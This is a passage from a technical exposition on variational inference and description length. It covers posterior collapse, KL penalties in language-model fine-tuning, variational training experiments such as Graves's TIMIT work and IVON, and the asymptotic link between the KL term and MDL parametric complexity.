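where $H(\text{data})$, the entropy, is the shortest average length that any code can reach. Suppose the entropy is 100 nats and the decoder reaches it without $z$. The exact posterior is then the prior, $q$ can match it perfectly, and the total is 100 nats. If the decoder does use $z$, the exact posterior usually has a complicated shape that a normal distribution cannot match. With a mismatch of 3 nats, the total is at least 103 nats, however well the decoder predicts. The cheapest code therefore leaves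 $z$ unused. Read as model complexity, a latent KL of zero would rank this very flexible decoder as the simplest possible model.

Chen and colleagues used the effect by restricting the decoder to a small window of neighbouring pixels. The decoder can model texture within the window, so only large-scale structure, such as the shape of an object, has to be encoded in $z$. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) argues that this sacrifices much of the decoder's power. Its method instead trains $z$ to also encode an auxiliary representation of the image. The code length then includes the bits for $z$ whether or not the autoregressive decoder uses it, so using $z$ can only help, however strong the decoder is.

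Collapse also occurs without an autoregressive decoder. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, studied decoders that add normal noise of a fixed variance to their output. They derived that collapse sets in approximately when the noise variance exceeds the variance of the data along their most variable direction. In a test on artificial data with a threshold of 1, they changed only the noise variance and kept the decoder's layers the same. A curve fitted to the results gives a latent KL of about 1.1 nats at a noise variance of 0.5, and zero above 1.

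### Charging for weights and latent variables together

Honkela and Valpola worked with models in which the objective includes both charges. Their $q$ treats all unknown quantities as independent, whether they are weights or latent variables, so the cost splits into one term for each:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(\theta_j) - \log p(\theta_j \mid \text{the variables it depends on})\big].$$

Each term is the net code length of one quantity, and seeing the terms separately helped them find a fault in their model. In that model, a few underlying signals, called sources, fed a layer of hidden nodes, which produced the observations. The hidden nodes were themselves noisy latent variables, and the model did worse than an older version in which they were exact functions of the sources.

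Several hidden nodes took about as many bits to encode as the sources. These nodes were meant only to help compute a nonlinear function, but they were carrying independent information, so they had become additional sources. Since the step from hidden nodes to observations was linear, the whole model was more linear than intended. Honkela and Valpola added temporary "evidence nodes" that held back the hidden nodes early in training and then faded out. With this change, the hidden nodes took fewer bits to encode and the recovered sources were less noisy.

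A second experiment tested whether penalizing parameters prevents overfitting. Independent component analysis is a method for separating mixed signals into independent sources, such as the voices in a recording of several speakers. A common algorithm, FastICA, searches for signals whose distributions are far from normal. With few samples and many dimensions, it can combine the noise into a "spike", a false source that is near zero everywhere except at one sample.

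Honkela and Valpola mixed three true sources and two noise signals into five dimensions and added 295 dimensions of pure noise, with only 400 samples. They started both FastICA and their own code-length method at the correct solution. FastICA moved to spikier signals, whose correlations with the true sources were 0.19, 0.27 and 0.24. The sources from the code-length method kept correlations of 0.86, 0.66 and 0.94. A spike shortens the description of one sample, but describing the spike's parameters adds at least as much length as it removes. With 4,000 samples, FastICA also stayed at the correct solution.

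Starting the algorithm at the true solution tests whether the objective has an optimum there, not whether the algorithm could find it. The two methods also use different models of the sources and the noise, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty on the weights. The penalty also does not correct a wrong model. On magnetic recordings of brain activity, the code-length method produced false sources that were active for one short stretch of time. These "bumps" shortened the code because the model treated successive moments as unrelated and had no shorter way to describe a slowly changing signal.

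### The KL penalty in fine-tuning language models

Developers of language models often fine-tune them with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, and then train the language model to produce texts with a high reward $r(x)$. To keep it close to the original model $\pi_0$, they subtract a penalty, so that the fine-tuned model $\pi_\theta$ maximises

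$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Both distributions in this divergence are over texts. The divergence is the average extra code length needed to encode the new model's texts with a code built for the old model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the objective is nevertheless an evidence lower bound. They take rewards to be zero or negative and read $\exp(r(x))$ as the probability that text $x$ meets the desired standard, an event they write as $O=1$. With $\beta = 1$,

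$$\log p(O=1) = \log \sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The original model $\pi_0$ is the prior, the fine-tuned model is the variational posterior, and the text $x$ replaces the weights from the earlier bound. The exact posterior is proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, so using a $\beta$ other than 1 is equivalent to dividing the reward $r(x)$ by $\beta$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that this posterior is also the best policy under the penalised objective.

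Suppose the original model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the second earns 2.2 more reward. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal model gives each answer half the time, and its divergence from the original is 0.51 nats. Without the penalty, the optimal model always gives the second answer. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the variety of the original model's texts. They concede that their account does not yet explain some regularities. For example, Bai and colleagues found that reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the divergence during training.

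*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods drop the KL penalty to allow larger changes, while other work finds that a carefully designed one improves reasoning and training stability. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several studies in which models did better without the penalty.

The penalty measures how much the model's output probabilities change, not how complex its weights are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual calculation, which subtracts the log-probability of each generated token (a word or part of a word) under the old model from its log-probability under the new one. The 0.51 nats in the example would be the same whether fine-tuning had altered a thousand weights or a billion. Reordering a network's hidden units changes many weights but no output, so it adds nothing to the penalty. Training also measures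 the divergence only on the prompts it uses, so a weight change that affects only the outputs for other prompts adds nothing either.

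## Training a neural network with the KL penalty

A KL penalty on the weights requires a distribution over them that training can adjust. The usual choice gives each weight $w_i$ its own normal distribution, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and treats the weights as independent. Researchers call this a mean-field posterior. It doubles the number of values to train, but the KL term is then just the earlier formula for two normal distributions, added up over the weights. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ for every weight, it is

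$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i \left[\log\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac12\right].$$

The expected misfit is harder to compute, because it is the network's loss averaged over all the weights $q$ might produce. Hinton and van Camp computed this average exactly, but only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. In *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Alex Graves estimated it by sampling, which works for any network whose gradients can be computed by backpropagation.

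### One training step

A training step with sampled weights runs as follows.

1. Draw a standard normal number $\varepsilon_i$ for each weight and set $w_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\varepsilon_i$.
2. Run the network with these weights on a small batch of examples and compute the gradient of the misfit.
3. Add the gradient of the KL term, which follows from the formula above without sampling.
4. Move every $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ a little in the direction that lowers the total.

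Writing $L(w)$ for the misfit $-\log p(D \mid w)$ on the whole data set, the gradients of the objective are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu_i} = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right] + \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_p^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial \sigma_i^2} = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}\right] + \frac12\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_p^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\right).$$

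Second derivatives take a lot of computation in a large network, so Graves replaced them with squared first derivatives. He expected this approximation to improve as the network fits the data better. He also found that one weight sample per example was usually enough for large data sets.

The width of $q$ stops changing when the second gradient is zero, which happens at

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2} + \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}\right].$$

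The last term is the curvature of the misfit, which measures how sharply the misfit rises as the weight moves away from its best value. In the earlier example with 99 measurements, the curvature is 99 and the prior contributes 1, so $\sigma_i = 1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, which is the width of the exact posterior. If a weight has no effect on the predictions, the curvature is zero and training returns the weight to the mean and width of the prior, where it adds no bits to the description length.

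### Paying for the weights once

When a network is trained in batches, the sender transmits the weights once for the whole data set but has to transmit the labels of every batch. Graves therefore divides the KL term by the number of batches before adding it to the misfit of one batch.

Suppose the 60,000 MNIST labels are split into 600 batches of 100 and the KL term is 60,000 nats. Each batch's loss should then include 100 nats of it, or one nat per label. A program that adds the full KL term to every batch's misfit counts it 600 times in each pass through the data. Many programs average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, and these must divide the KL term by 60,000.

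### Weight decay, L1 and weight noise

Several standard training methods minimise the same objective with a restricted $q$. If $q$ puts all its probability on one weight vector, the expected misfit becomes the ordinary loss and the KL term becomes $-\log p(w)$ plus a constant. A normal prior then gives weight decay, as it did for the two-part code. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, gives the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. A uniform prior gives all weights the same penalty, so training minimises the loss alone, which is maximum likelihood. If $q$ instead has a fixed width and the prior is uniform, training minimises the loss with random noise of constant size added to the weights, an older technique called weight noise.

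The constant has no effect on training because its gradient is zero, but a code length must include it. It depends on the spacing of the grid used to send the weights, and with a point mass no returned bits cancel it. In a network with 139,536 weights, the size Graves used, making the grid ten times finer adds about 464,000 bits. Weight decay does not specify a grid, so the value of its penalty is not a number of bits. Graves notes that the constant is usually too large for the network to compress the labels at all.

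One can also start from a penalty and ask whether it is the KL divergence to some prior. Wolinski, Charpiat and Ollivier (2020), in *An Equivalence between Bayesian Priors and Penalties in Variational Inference*, answer this for families of $q$ that can shift without changing shape. The KL divergence splits into two parts,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = -\text{entropy}(q) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(w)],$$

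and the second part is the logarithm of the prior, blurred by the shape of $q$. Wolinski and colleagues reverse the blurring with a Fourier transform, which yields a candidate for $\log p$. Under some technical conditions, the penalty corresponds to a prior only if this candidate is the same for every width of $q$ and its exponential has a finite integral.

Wolinski and colleagues prove that, when $q$ is normal, a penalty of the form $a(\sigma^2) + b(\sigma^2)\mu^2$, with any functions $a$ and $b$, can be a KL term only if the prior is normal with mean zero. The prior's variance is then the only free number. A penalty on the means alone therefore doesn't correspond to any prior if training also adjusts the variances. Multiplying the normal KL term by a factor other than 1 also gives a penalty that doesn't correspond to any prior, because the factor changes the coefficient of $\log\sigma^2$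 and changing the prior variance can't restore it.

When $q$ is a point mass, weight decay and L1 correspond to priors, and Wolinski and colleagues used this correspondence to predict how strong the penalty should be. They set the prior's variance to that of a standard random initialisation, which is one divided by the number of inputs to a unit, then trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with four penalties each. In all eight cases, the penalty worked best at a strength about 3 to 100 times lower than predicted. They suggest that the Bayesian account may regularise too strongly, and that a prior based on initialisation may be wrong because it ignores a layer's position in the network.

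### The cost of a fitted prior

Hinton and van Camp called their fitted prior "a funny kind of prior" and left its mean and variance out of the total description length. They point out that the total could include these numbers if the sender coded them with a second prior, agreed in advance. Graves also fitted the prior without counting the bits needed to describe it, setting its mean and variance to their best values. The best mean is the average of the $\mu_i$, and the best variance is the average of $\sigma_i^2 + (\mu_i - \text{mean})^2$.

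Omitting the prior's mean and width from the description length is harmless when they are only two numbers. At 32 bits each they would add 64 bits, while the weights of Graves's best network take about 74,000. But if the prior had a separate mean and width for every weight, training would set the prior equal to $q$ and the KL term would be zero. The prior would then contain everything the network had learned about the labels, and the description length would not include it. Graves warns that the link between compression and generalization breaks down if the prior, or the software that defines the network, encodes a significant amount of information about the data.

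A fitted prior causes a different problem when $q$ is a point mass. A probability density has no upper limit, so if the weights and the prior's width shrink towards zero together, $-\log p(w)$ falls without bound. The misfit cannot offset this fall, because it rises only to the level of a network that ignores its input. In Graves's speech experiments with weight decay, the fitted prior's variance shrank to about 0.003 and the error was 35.1%, compared with 27.4% when the variance was fixed at 0.1. A normal $q$ with a normal prior avoids this problem because its KL term cannot be negative.

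### The peptide experiment

Hinton and van Camp tested their method on one task, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measured properties. They deliberately trained on only 105 molecules and kept 420 for testing. Their network had four hidden units and 521 weights, about five per training molecule. The prior was a mixture of five normal distributions, which was also fitted during training.

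With the full KL term from the start, all the weights quickly became equal and the network used only its output bias, so it predicted the average effectiveness for every molecule. To avoid this, they multiplied the KL term by 0.05 at first and raised the factor in steps to 1, with 100 updates at each value. They ran this five times from different starting points and reported the run with the lowest final cost. The table gives that run's squared error on the test molecules, divided by the error from always guessing their average.

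| Model | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Network, no penalty | 0.967 |
| Network, weight decay tuned on part of the training set | 0.317 |
| Network, weight decay raised gradually and tuned on the test set | 0.291 |
| Network, KL penalty | 0.286 |
| Linear regression, no penalty | 35.6 |
| Linear regression, squared penalty tuned on the test set | 0.291 |

The KL penalty clearly prevented overfitting without a separate search for the right penalty strength. But it did only slightly better than well-tuned weight decay, and a linear model did almost as well as the network. The weights formed three fairly sharp clusters, which took few bits to encode under the mixture prior.

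The trivial solution, whose weights were all equal apart from the output bias, had the shortest total description, but its relative error was about 1.0. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their way of describing the weights. The good result in the table came from a solution that the gradual schedule reached but that strict minimisation of the description length would have rejected.

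The trivial network can give the shortest description because a network can save only a few bits when it has just 105 numbers to predict. If the training error had equalled the test error of 0.286, the network's predictions would have saved only about 95 bits compared with guessing the average, or 0.18 bits per weight. The real saving was probably larger, because training errors tend to be lower than test errors. Even so, sending the mixture prior's 14 free numbers at seven bits each would take 98 bits, so the uncounted bits for the prior were not obviously negligible.

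### The speech experiment

Graves used much more data. He trained a recurrent network with 139,536 weights to transcribe the phonemes (basic sounds) in TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences, with 3,696 recordings for training and 192 for testing. He used the same network with different choices of $q$ and prior, so his results also let us compare the special cases. The compression ratio is the total code length, including the code for the weights, divided by the length of a code that treats all 39 phonemes as equally likely.

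| $q$ | Prior | Phoneme error | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Uniform (maximum likelihood) | 27.1% | – |
| Point mass | Normal, fixed (weight decay) | 27.4% | – |
| Point mass | Laplace, fixed (L1) | 26.0% | – |
| Normal, fixed width | Uniform (weight noise) | 25.4% | – |
| Normal, fixed width | Normal, fitted | 24.7% | 0.542 |
| Normal, trained widths | Normal, fitted | 23.8% | 0.286 |

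Only the last two rows have a compression ratio, because the other rows depend on an unspecified grid. The best network used about 1.5 bits per phoneme, including the bits for its weights, compared with a benchmark of 5.3. The weights took 0.53 bits each on average, whereas a computer would normally store each in 32 bits. The benchmark is easy to beat because it ignores that some phonemes are more common than others.

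The two networks with a compression ratio could train on all 3,696 recordings. The others trained on about 5% less data, because 184 recordings were held out to determine when to stop training before overfitting. But the full method needed 384 passes through the data, compared with 44 for maximum likelihood.

Graves then used $q$ to remove weights. A weight is a good candidate for removal if zero is a likely value for it under $q$, which for a normal distribution means that $|\mu_i|/\sigma_i$ is small. Removing the weights with a ratio below 0.5 left 22.3% of them and raised the error from 23.8% to 24.0%. Retraining the smaller network lowered the error to 23.3%. With a threshold of 2, 11.5% of the weights remained, and the error was 28.0% before retraining and 24.5% after. By then, another kind of network had reached 20.5% on TIMIT.

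### Removing whole units

Removing scattered weights saves less storage than the percentages suggest, because the file must also record the positions of those that remain. *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning* (Louizos, Ullrich and Welling, 2017) describes a method that removes whole units instead. Havasi and colleagues compared MIRACLE with this method. All the weights attached to a unit share a scale factor, and the prior strongly favours scales near zero. If $q$ for a scale is mostly noise or lies close to zero, the method deletes the unit and its weights. It then uses the average variance of the remaining weights in a layer to set the number of bits for each one.

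On LeNet-5, this reduced the four layers from 20, 50, 800 and 500 units to 5, 10, 76 and 16. Louizos and colleagues also restricted the weights to 32 shared values. Together, the two steps made the file 771 times smaller and raised the error from 0.9% to 1.0%. For VGG on CIFAR-10, the file became 116 times smaller and the error rose from 8.4% to 9.2%.

The compressed file stores fixed values for the surviving weights, so the KL term guides the compression but does not equal the file's size. One of the two priors that Louizos and colleagues tried, the log-uniform, has no finite integral, so no code matches it and its KL term is defined only up to a constant. Training still needed care. Louizos and colleagues found it helpful to phase in the KL term gradually, as Hinton and van Camp had done, and VGG lost 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy unless training started from the weights of an ordinary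 trained network.

### Variational training of large networks

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks were small and the methods did not scale well. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), Shen, Daheim and colleagues introduced IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), an optimiser that trains a normal $q$ at close to the cost of Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks. It minimises

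$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\text{average loss per example}\big] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

When $\lambda$ equals the number of training examples $N$ and the loss is a negative log-likelihood, this is the variational code length.

IVON needs the curvature of the loss to set the widths, and it estimates the curvature from gradients it already has. At each step it draws weights from $q$, computes the gradient $\hat g_i$ of the average loss there, and forms

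$$\hat h_i = \hat g_i\,\frac{w_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

If the gradient tends to be positive when the noise has pushed a weight up and negative when it has pushed the weight down, the loss curves upwards and $\hat h_i$ is positive on average. IVON keeps a running average $h_i$ of these estimates and sets

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{\lambda(h_i + \delta)},$$

where $\delta$ is the weight decay. With $\lambda = N$, this is the earlier equation for the width of $q$: $\lambda h_i$ is the curvature of the total misfit, and $\lambda\delta$ is the prior's $1/\sigma_p^2$. The optimiser also divides each step of the mean by $h_i + \delta$. Adam keeps a similar running average of squared gradients and divides by its square root, and *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) matches the two algorithms line by line.

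Shen and colleagues used IVON to train language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on about 49 billion tokens. The largest, with 773 million weights, reached a perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. This saves about 0.045 bits per token on new text. With IVON, the image classifier ResNet-50 reached 77.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.2% for AdamW and 76.6% for plain gradient descent with momentum. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning that they more closely matched how often it was right. On CIFAR-10, older variational training by gradient descent on means and widths reached 91.1%, compared with 91.9% for ordinary gradient descent and 92.7% for IVON. IVON took about 20% longer than AdamW on the two smaller language models.

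For most of these runs, Shen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to about $N$, so the KL term had its full weight. On ImageNet, $\lambda$ was exactly the number of training images, 1,281,167, and the weight decay of 0.00005 corresponds to a prior with a standard deviation of about 0.125. They used a larger $\lambda$ for fine-tuning on very small data sets, which improved accuracy and stabilised training.

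*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) applied IVON to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a pretrained model and trains a small set of added weights. Training with IVON and then removing the 10% of added weights with the largest variance raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on six question-answering data sets to 80.8%, from 79.5% with AdamW. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) used IVON in reinforcement learning, where different draws from $q$ let a language model try different solutions to a problem. The best variant raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 43.0% to 44.0% for Olmo 3 and from 45.4% to 46.9% for Qwen2.5-Math, each with about 7 billion weights.

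Dividing $N$ by $\lambda$ gives the weight of the KL term relative to the ELBO:

| Training run | $\lambda$ | Training examples | Weight of the KL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, from scratch | 1.28 million | 1.28 million | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B on BoolQ, fine-tuning | 1 million | about 9,400 | 0.009 |
| Olmo 3, reinforcement learning | 1 billion | about 17,000 | 0.000017 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, reinforcement learning | 10 billion | about 17,000 | 0.0000017 |

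With a weight below 1, training treats the data as if there were more than there are, so the objective is no longer the length of a message about the actual labels. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the loss is not a negative log-likelihood either, so no value of $\lambda$ would make the objective a code length. $\lambda$ is chosen for practical reasons. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ to 100 million for Olmo 3, their best variant's score collapsed to zero, and they advise tuning $\lambda$ for each model. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) also recommends a large $\lambda$ for stability, together with a small starting value for the curvature. A modified version of IVON in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) brought modest further gains in fine-tuning but took longer to run.

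The widths that IVON learns may also be a poor measure of how precisely the data determine each weight. Before reinforcement learning, Venkatkrishna and colleagues fine-tuned their models with IVON on about two million worked examples. Afterwards, fewer than 8% of the curvature estimates for Olmo 3 had moved more than 10% from their shared starting value. More than 92% of the widths were therefore still within about 5% of their starting values, which the experimenters had set through $\lambda$ and the initial curvature. The small differences in width that IVON learned during reinforcement learning did matter, though. Replacing them with the same amount of noise for every weight, while keeping the overall size of the noise unchanged, made the best variant worse than ordinary training.

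## The large-sample equivalence and its conditions

Bits-back coding turns the KL term after $n$ observations, $K_n$, into a number of bits for any $n$, but it does not relate that number to $C_n$, the parametric complexity of MDL theory. The two can agree only as $n$ grows, in three senses that differ greatly in strength.

- Agreement per observation: $(K_n - C_n)/n$ tends to zero.
- Agreement in the coefficient of $\log n$: both equal $c\log n$ plus a bounded amount, with the same $c$.
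- Agreement up to a vanishing error: $K_n - C_n$ itself tends to zero.

Agreement per observation between the KL term and the parametric complexity is a weak result, because a penalty ten times as large would also go to zero when divided by $n$ as $n$ grows. For a well-behaved model with ten parameters and a million observations, both quantities are around 100 bits, or 0.0001 bits per observation. If their difference went to zero even before dividing by $n$, we could use the KL term in place of parametric complexity when comparing two models.

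### The KL term of a regular model

A model with $d$ parameters is regular if different parameter values always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible. The matrix $I(w)$ contains the second derivatives of the misfit for one observation, averaged over data that the model itself generates at $w$. Suppose that the data come from such a model, and let $\hat w$ be the best-fitting weights. With enough data, the misfit near $\hat w$ is close to a quadratic bowl:

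$$-\log p(D \mid w) \approx -\log p(D \mid \hat w) + \frac{n}{2}(w-\hat w)^{\top} I\,(w-\hat w).$$

The bowl becomes steeper in proportion to $n$, while the prior stays the same. Eventually the prior is nearly constant over the small region that fits the data well, and the exact posterior is close to a normal distribution with mean $\hat w$ and covariance matrix $(nI)^{-1}$. The Laplace approximation uses this normal distribution in place of the posterior. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which the posterior converges to it.

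The KL term is minus the entropy of $q$, minus the average of $\log p(w)$. If $q$ is the exact posterior, its entropy is approximately $\tfrac d2\log(2\pi e) - \tfrac12\log\det(nI)$. Since $\det(nI) = n^d\det I$, the KL term is

$$K_n \approx \frac d2\log n + \frac12\log\det I(\hat w) - \log p(\hat w) - \frac d2\log(2\pi e).$$

The first term grows as the posterior narrows. Quadrupling the data halves the posterior standard deviation of every weight, which adds one bit per weight to this term.

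The expected misfit is larger than the misfit at $\hat w$, because draws from $q$ miss the bottom of the bowl. In each of the $d$ independent directions, the variance of $q$ times the curvature of the misfit is one, so the quadratic term averages to

$$\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[(w-\hat w)^{\top} nI\,(w-\hat w)\big] = \frac d2 .$$

Adding the two parts gives the Bayesian code length:

$$-\log p(D) \approx -\log p(D \mid \hat w) + \frac d2\log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \frac12\log\det I(\hat w) - \log p(\hat w).$$

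Lanterman reaches the same total by applying Laplace's method directly to the evidence integral. Keeping only the terms that grow with $n$ leaves the misfit of the best weights plus $\tfrac d2\log n$. This is half of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz introduced in 1978 as a rule for choosing between models. The $\tfrac d2\log n$ term appears whatever prior probabilities the models have, so Lanterman calls it misleading to read the term as the logarithm of a prior that favours small models, as some applied papers do.

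The extra $d/2$ nats in the misfit explain why Bayesian and MDL accounts of the same total divide it differently. Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, rearrange Bayes' rule into a division that is exact at every sample size:

$$-\log p(D) = -\log p(D \mid \tilde w) + \log\frac{p(\tilde w \mid D)}{p(\tilde w)},$$

where $\tilde w$ is the peak of the posterior. They call the last term flexibility. The KL term of the exact posterior is the same log-ratio averaged over the posterior instead of taken at its peak. For a normal distribution, the log-density at the peak is $d/2$ above its average, so for large $n$ the flexibility exceeds the KL term by $d/2$. MDL measures complexity against the best fit, as flexibility does, while variational inference puts those $d/2$ nats into the misfit.

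### Jeffreys' prior and parametric complexity

The formula for $K_n$ still contains the prior. Parametric complexity does not, and has its own large-sample expansion, which Grünwald gives as

$$C_n = \frac d2\log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log\int\sqrt{\det I(w)}\,dw + o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ is an error that tends to zero. Statisticians rely on this expansion because the exact sum is out of reach even for simple models. *Higher-order asymptotics for the parametric complexity* (2015) points out that for a logistic regression with 100 yes-or-no outcomes, the sum has about $1.27\times10^{30}$ terms.

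The two formulas match for one particular prior, Jeffreys' prior, whose density is proportional to $\sqrt{\det I(w)}$:

$$p(w) = \frac{\sqrt{\det I(w)}}{\int\sqrt{\det I(v)}\,dv}.$$

Substituting it into the formula for $K_n$ cancels $\tfrac12\log\det I$ and leaves

$$K_n \approx \frac d2\log\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log\int\sqrt{\det I(w)}\,dw - \frac d2 = C_n - \frac d2 .$$

The cancellation occurs because Jeffreys' prior is denser where the data determine the weights more precisely. The posterior occupies a smaller volume there, proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det I}$, and the prior density is higher by the inverse factor, so the posterior always covers about the same share of the prior's mass. The KL term therefore does not depend on where the weights end up, just as the regret of the NML code does not depend on the data.

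Even then, the KL term is $d/2$ nats below the parametric complexity. The difference is the extra misfit from the previous calculation, so only the sum of the KL term and the expected misfit approaches the NML code length. For 1,000 tosses of a coin of unknown bias, the integral is $\pi$, so the parametric complexity is about 5.31 bits and the KL term is about 4.59 bits. The difference of about 0.72 bits is the half nat of extra misfit.

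The integral also matters when two models have the same number of parameters, as Stevens' and Fechner's laws do. Their $\log n$ terms cancel, so for large samples the difference in parametric complexity comes entirely from the integral. BIC omits the integral, so it always selects the law that fits better, even when that law fits better only because it is more flexible.

### An unknown mean

Measurements of an unknown mean, with normal errors of standard deviation 1, allow an exact check. Let the prior be $N(0,1)$ and suppose the posterior mean is 0.5. The posterior variance is $1/(n+1)$, so the KL term in nats is

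$$K_n = \frac12\left[\log(n+1) + \frac{1}{n+1} + 0.25 - 1\right].$$

| Observations | KL term (bits) | $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ (bits) | Misfit above the best fit (bits) | KL term per observation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.66 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.44 | 4.98 | 0.72 | 0.0044 |
| 100,000 | 7.76 | 8.30 | 0.72 | 0.000078 |

As $n$ grows, the KL term soon settles at 0.54 bits below $\tfrac12\log_2 n$. The coefficient of $\log n$ is right, but the 0.54-bit difference does not shrink. With the extra misfit included, the Bayesian code length is 0.18 bits above half the BIC.

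The 0.54 bits are specific to this prior and posterior mean. With a prior standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the KL term at $n = 1{,}000$ is 7.59 bits, although the data and model class are the same. The wider prior adds about 3.1 bits, as much as 80 times more data would have added.

The parametric complexity of this model is infinite, so the KL term cannot approach it. Grünwald and Roos explain that the normalising integral diverges for nearly all parametric models whose data have no upper or lower limit. One remedy is to restrict the parameter. If the mean must lie between −1 and 1, Jeffreys' prior is uniform on that interval. At $n = 1{,}000$ the KL term is then 3.94 bits and the extra misfit is 0.72 bits, a total of 4.66 bits, compared with an exact parametric complexity of 4.71 bits. At $n = 100{,}000$ the total and the parametric complexity differ by 0.006 bits. Allowing means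 between −10 and 10 raises the parametric complexity at $n = 1{,}000$ to 7.98 bits.

Grünwald and Roos describe a more general remedy, which multiplies the likelihood by a "luckiness function" of the parameter before maximising and normalising. This makes the complexity finite, but its value then depends on the user's choice of function, much as the KL term depends on the prior.

### The cost of ignoring correlations

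So far, $q$ has been the exact posterior. A mean-field $q$ cannot match a posterior in which the weights are correlated. Wang and Blei (2017), in *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes*, show which distribution comes closest. If the posterior is normal with precision matrix $\Lambda$ (the inverse of its covariance matrix), the best mean-field normal has the same mean, and the precision of each weight is the corresponding diagonal entry $\Lambda_{ii}$. The posterior gap is then

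$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big) = \frac12\Big[\operatorname{tr}\big(\Lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(\Lambda)^{-1}\big) - d + \log\frac{\prod_i\Lambda_{ii}}{\det\Lambda}\Big] = \frac12\log\frac{\prod_i\Lambda_{ii}}{\det\Lambda},$$

because the trace equals $d$. In a regular model $\Lambda = nI$, and the factor $n^d$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the gap does not depend on $n$.

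The entire gap is in the KL term. The expected misfit exceeds that of the best fit by half the same trace, again $d/2$, so on average the mean-field $q$ predicts the data as well as draws from the exact posterior do. But $q$ is narrower than the posterior, and a narrower distribution takes more bits to specify.

If two weights have a posterior correlation of 0.99 and each has a standard deviation of 1 in the exact posterior, the mean-field $q$ gives each a standard deviation of only 0.14. This keeps its draws inside the thin diagonal ridge where the two weights compensate for each other. The gap is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-0.99^2)$, or 2.83 bits. With a million weights in 500,000 such pairs, the gap would add 1.4 million bits to the KL term, and more data would not reduce that amount.

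For a regular model, the KL term has the same coefficient of $\log n$ as the MDL penalty. This is true for any smooth prior that is positive at the true weights, whether $q$ is mean-field or the exact posterior. The KL term alone does not match the MDL penalty up to a vanishing error, unless the different constants happen to cancel. The total code length does match the MDL code length up to a vanishing error, but only with Jeffreys' prior and a $q$ that can represent the correlations. The leftover terms are constant in $n$ but depend on $d$. For a million weights, the $d/2$ nats alone are about 720,000 bits.

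### Theorems for variational posteriors

The calculation for mean-field $q$ assumed an exactly normal posterior. Wang and Blei prove a variational version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which covers posteriors that become normal only as the sample grows. The theorem requires a fixed number of parameters, a prior that is continuous and positive around the true value, statistical tests that can eventually tell the true value from all distant ones, and a log-likelihood that is locally close to a quadratic. Under these conditions, the variational posterior concentrates on the true parameter value. Rescaled to constant width, it converges to the normal distribution with the diagonal precisions.

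Wang and Blei explain that even a crude $q$ finds the true value because the exact posterior shrinks to a single point, and the coordinates of a distribution concentrated on a single point are independent. The mean-field restriction therefore does not affect the location of $q$ in the limit. But it still leaves $q$ too narrow, so intervals computed from $q$ can contain the true value less often than they should.

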